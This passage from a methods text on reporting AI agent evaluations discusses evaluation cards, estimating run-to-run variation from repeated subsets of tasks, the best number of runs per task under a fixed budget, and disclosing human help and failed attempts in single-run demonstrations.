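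Mustahsan and colleagues propose an *evaluation card* that includes some of the same information. It lists the benchmark, the agent's settings, the number of runs, the scoring method, the accuracy with its confidence interval, the ICC and known limitations. It has no field for a selection rule or human help, which a benchmark report can often omit but a report of a demonstration needs.

### The objection of cost

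Developers who can't afford to repeat every demonstration can still disclose most of this information, because it describes runs that already exist. Someone who recorded nine failures before a success only has to count them. Repeating a demonstration is also often cheap. Ten runs at the price of the best job-shop session would cost about $100.

A tester who has run each task in a benchmark once can measure run-to-run variation by repeating only some of the tasks. If the two runs disagree on a share d of the repeated tasks, V_within is about d/2. For example, repeating 100 randomly chosen tasks from a 500-task benchmark adds 20% to the number of runs. If 20 of the 100 pairs disagree, V_within is about 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.15.

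Repetition is also a better use of money when tasks are expensive to prepare. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per task as

√[(V_within / V_between) · (cost of preparing a task / cost of one run)]

For an agent like A, if preparing and checking a new task uses as much of the budget as 50 runs, the formula gives about five runs per task. If preparing and checking uses none of the budget, it is best to run each task once and use the rest of the budget for more tasks.

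One run per task is also enough for a valid confidence interval around the average for similar tasks if there are many tasks, because the differences between single results already contain both kinds of variation. But the two kinds can't be separated, so a report based on single runs couldn't distinguish an agent like A from one like B.

If the demonstration is a single run of a single task, the presenter can still state the configuration, the human help, the cost and the number of earlier attempts, and publish the full trajectory. A success then shows that the agent can do the task under those conditions. The presenter can't give a standard deviation, an ICC or the run's position among other runs, and should write "variation not measured" so that viewers don't assume there was none. A measure of variation from repeated runs of a similar agent may help, as long as the caption gives its source.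 If nobody counted the earlier attempts, the presenter should state that in the caption too.
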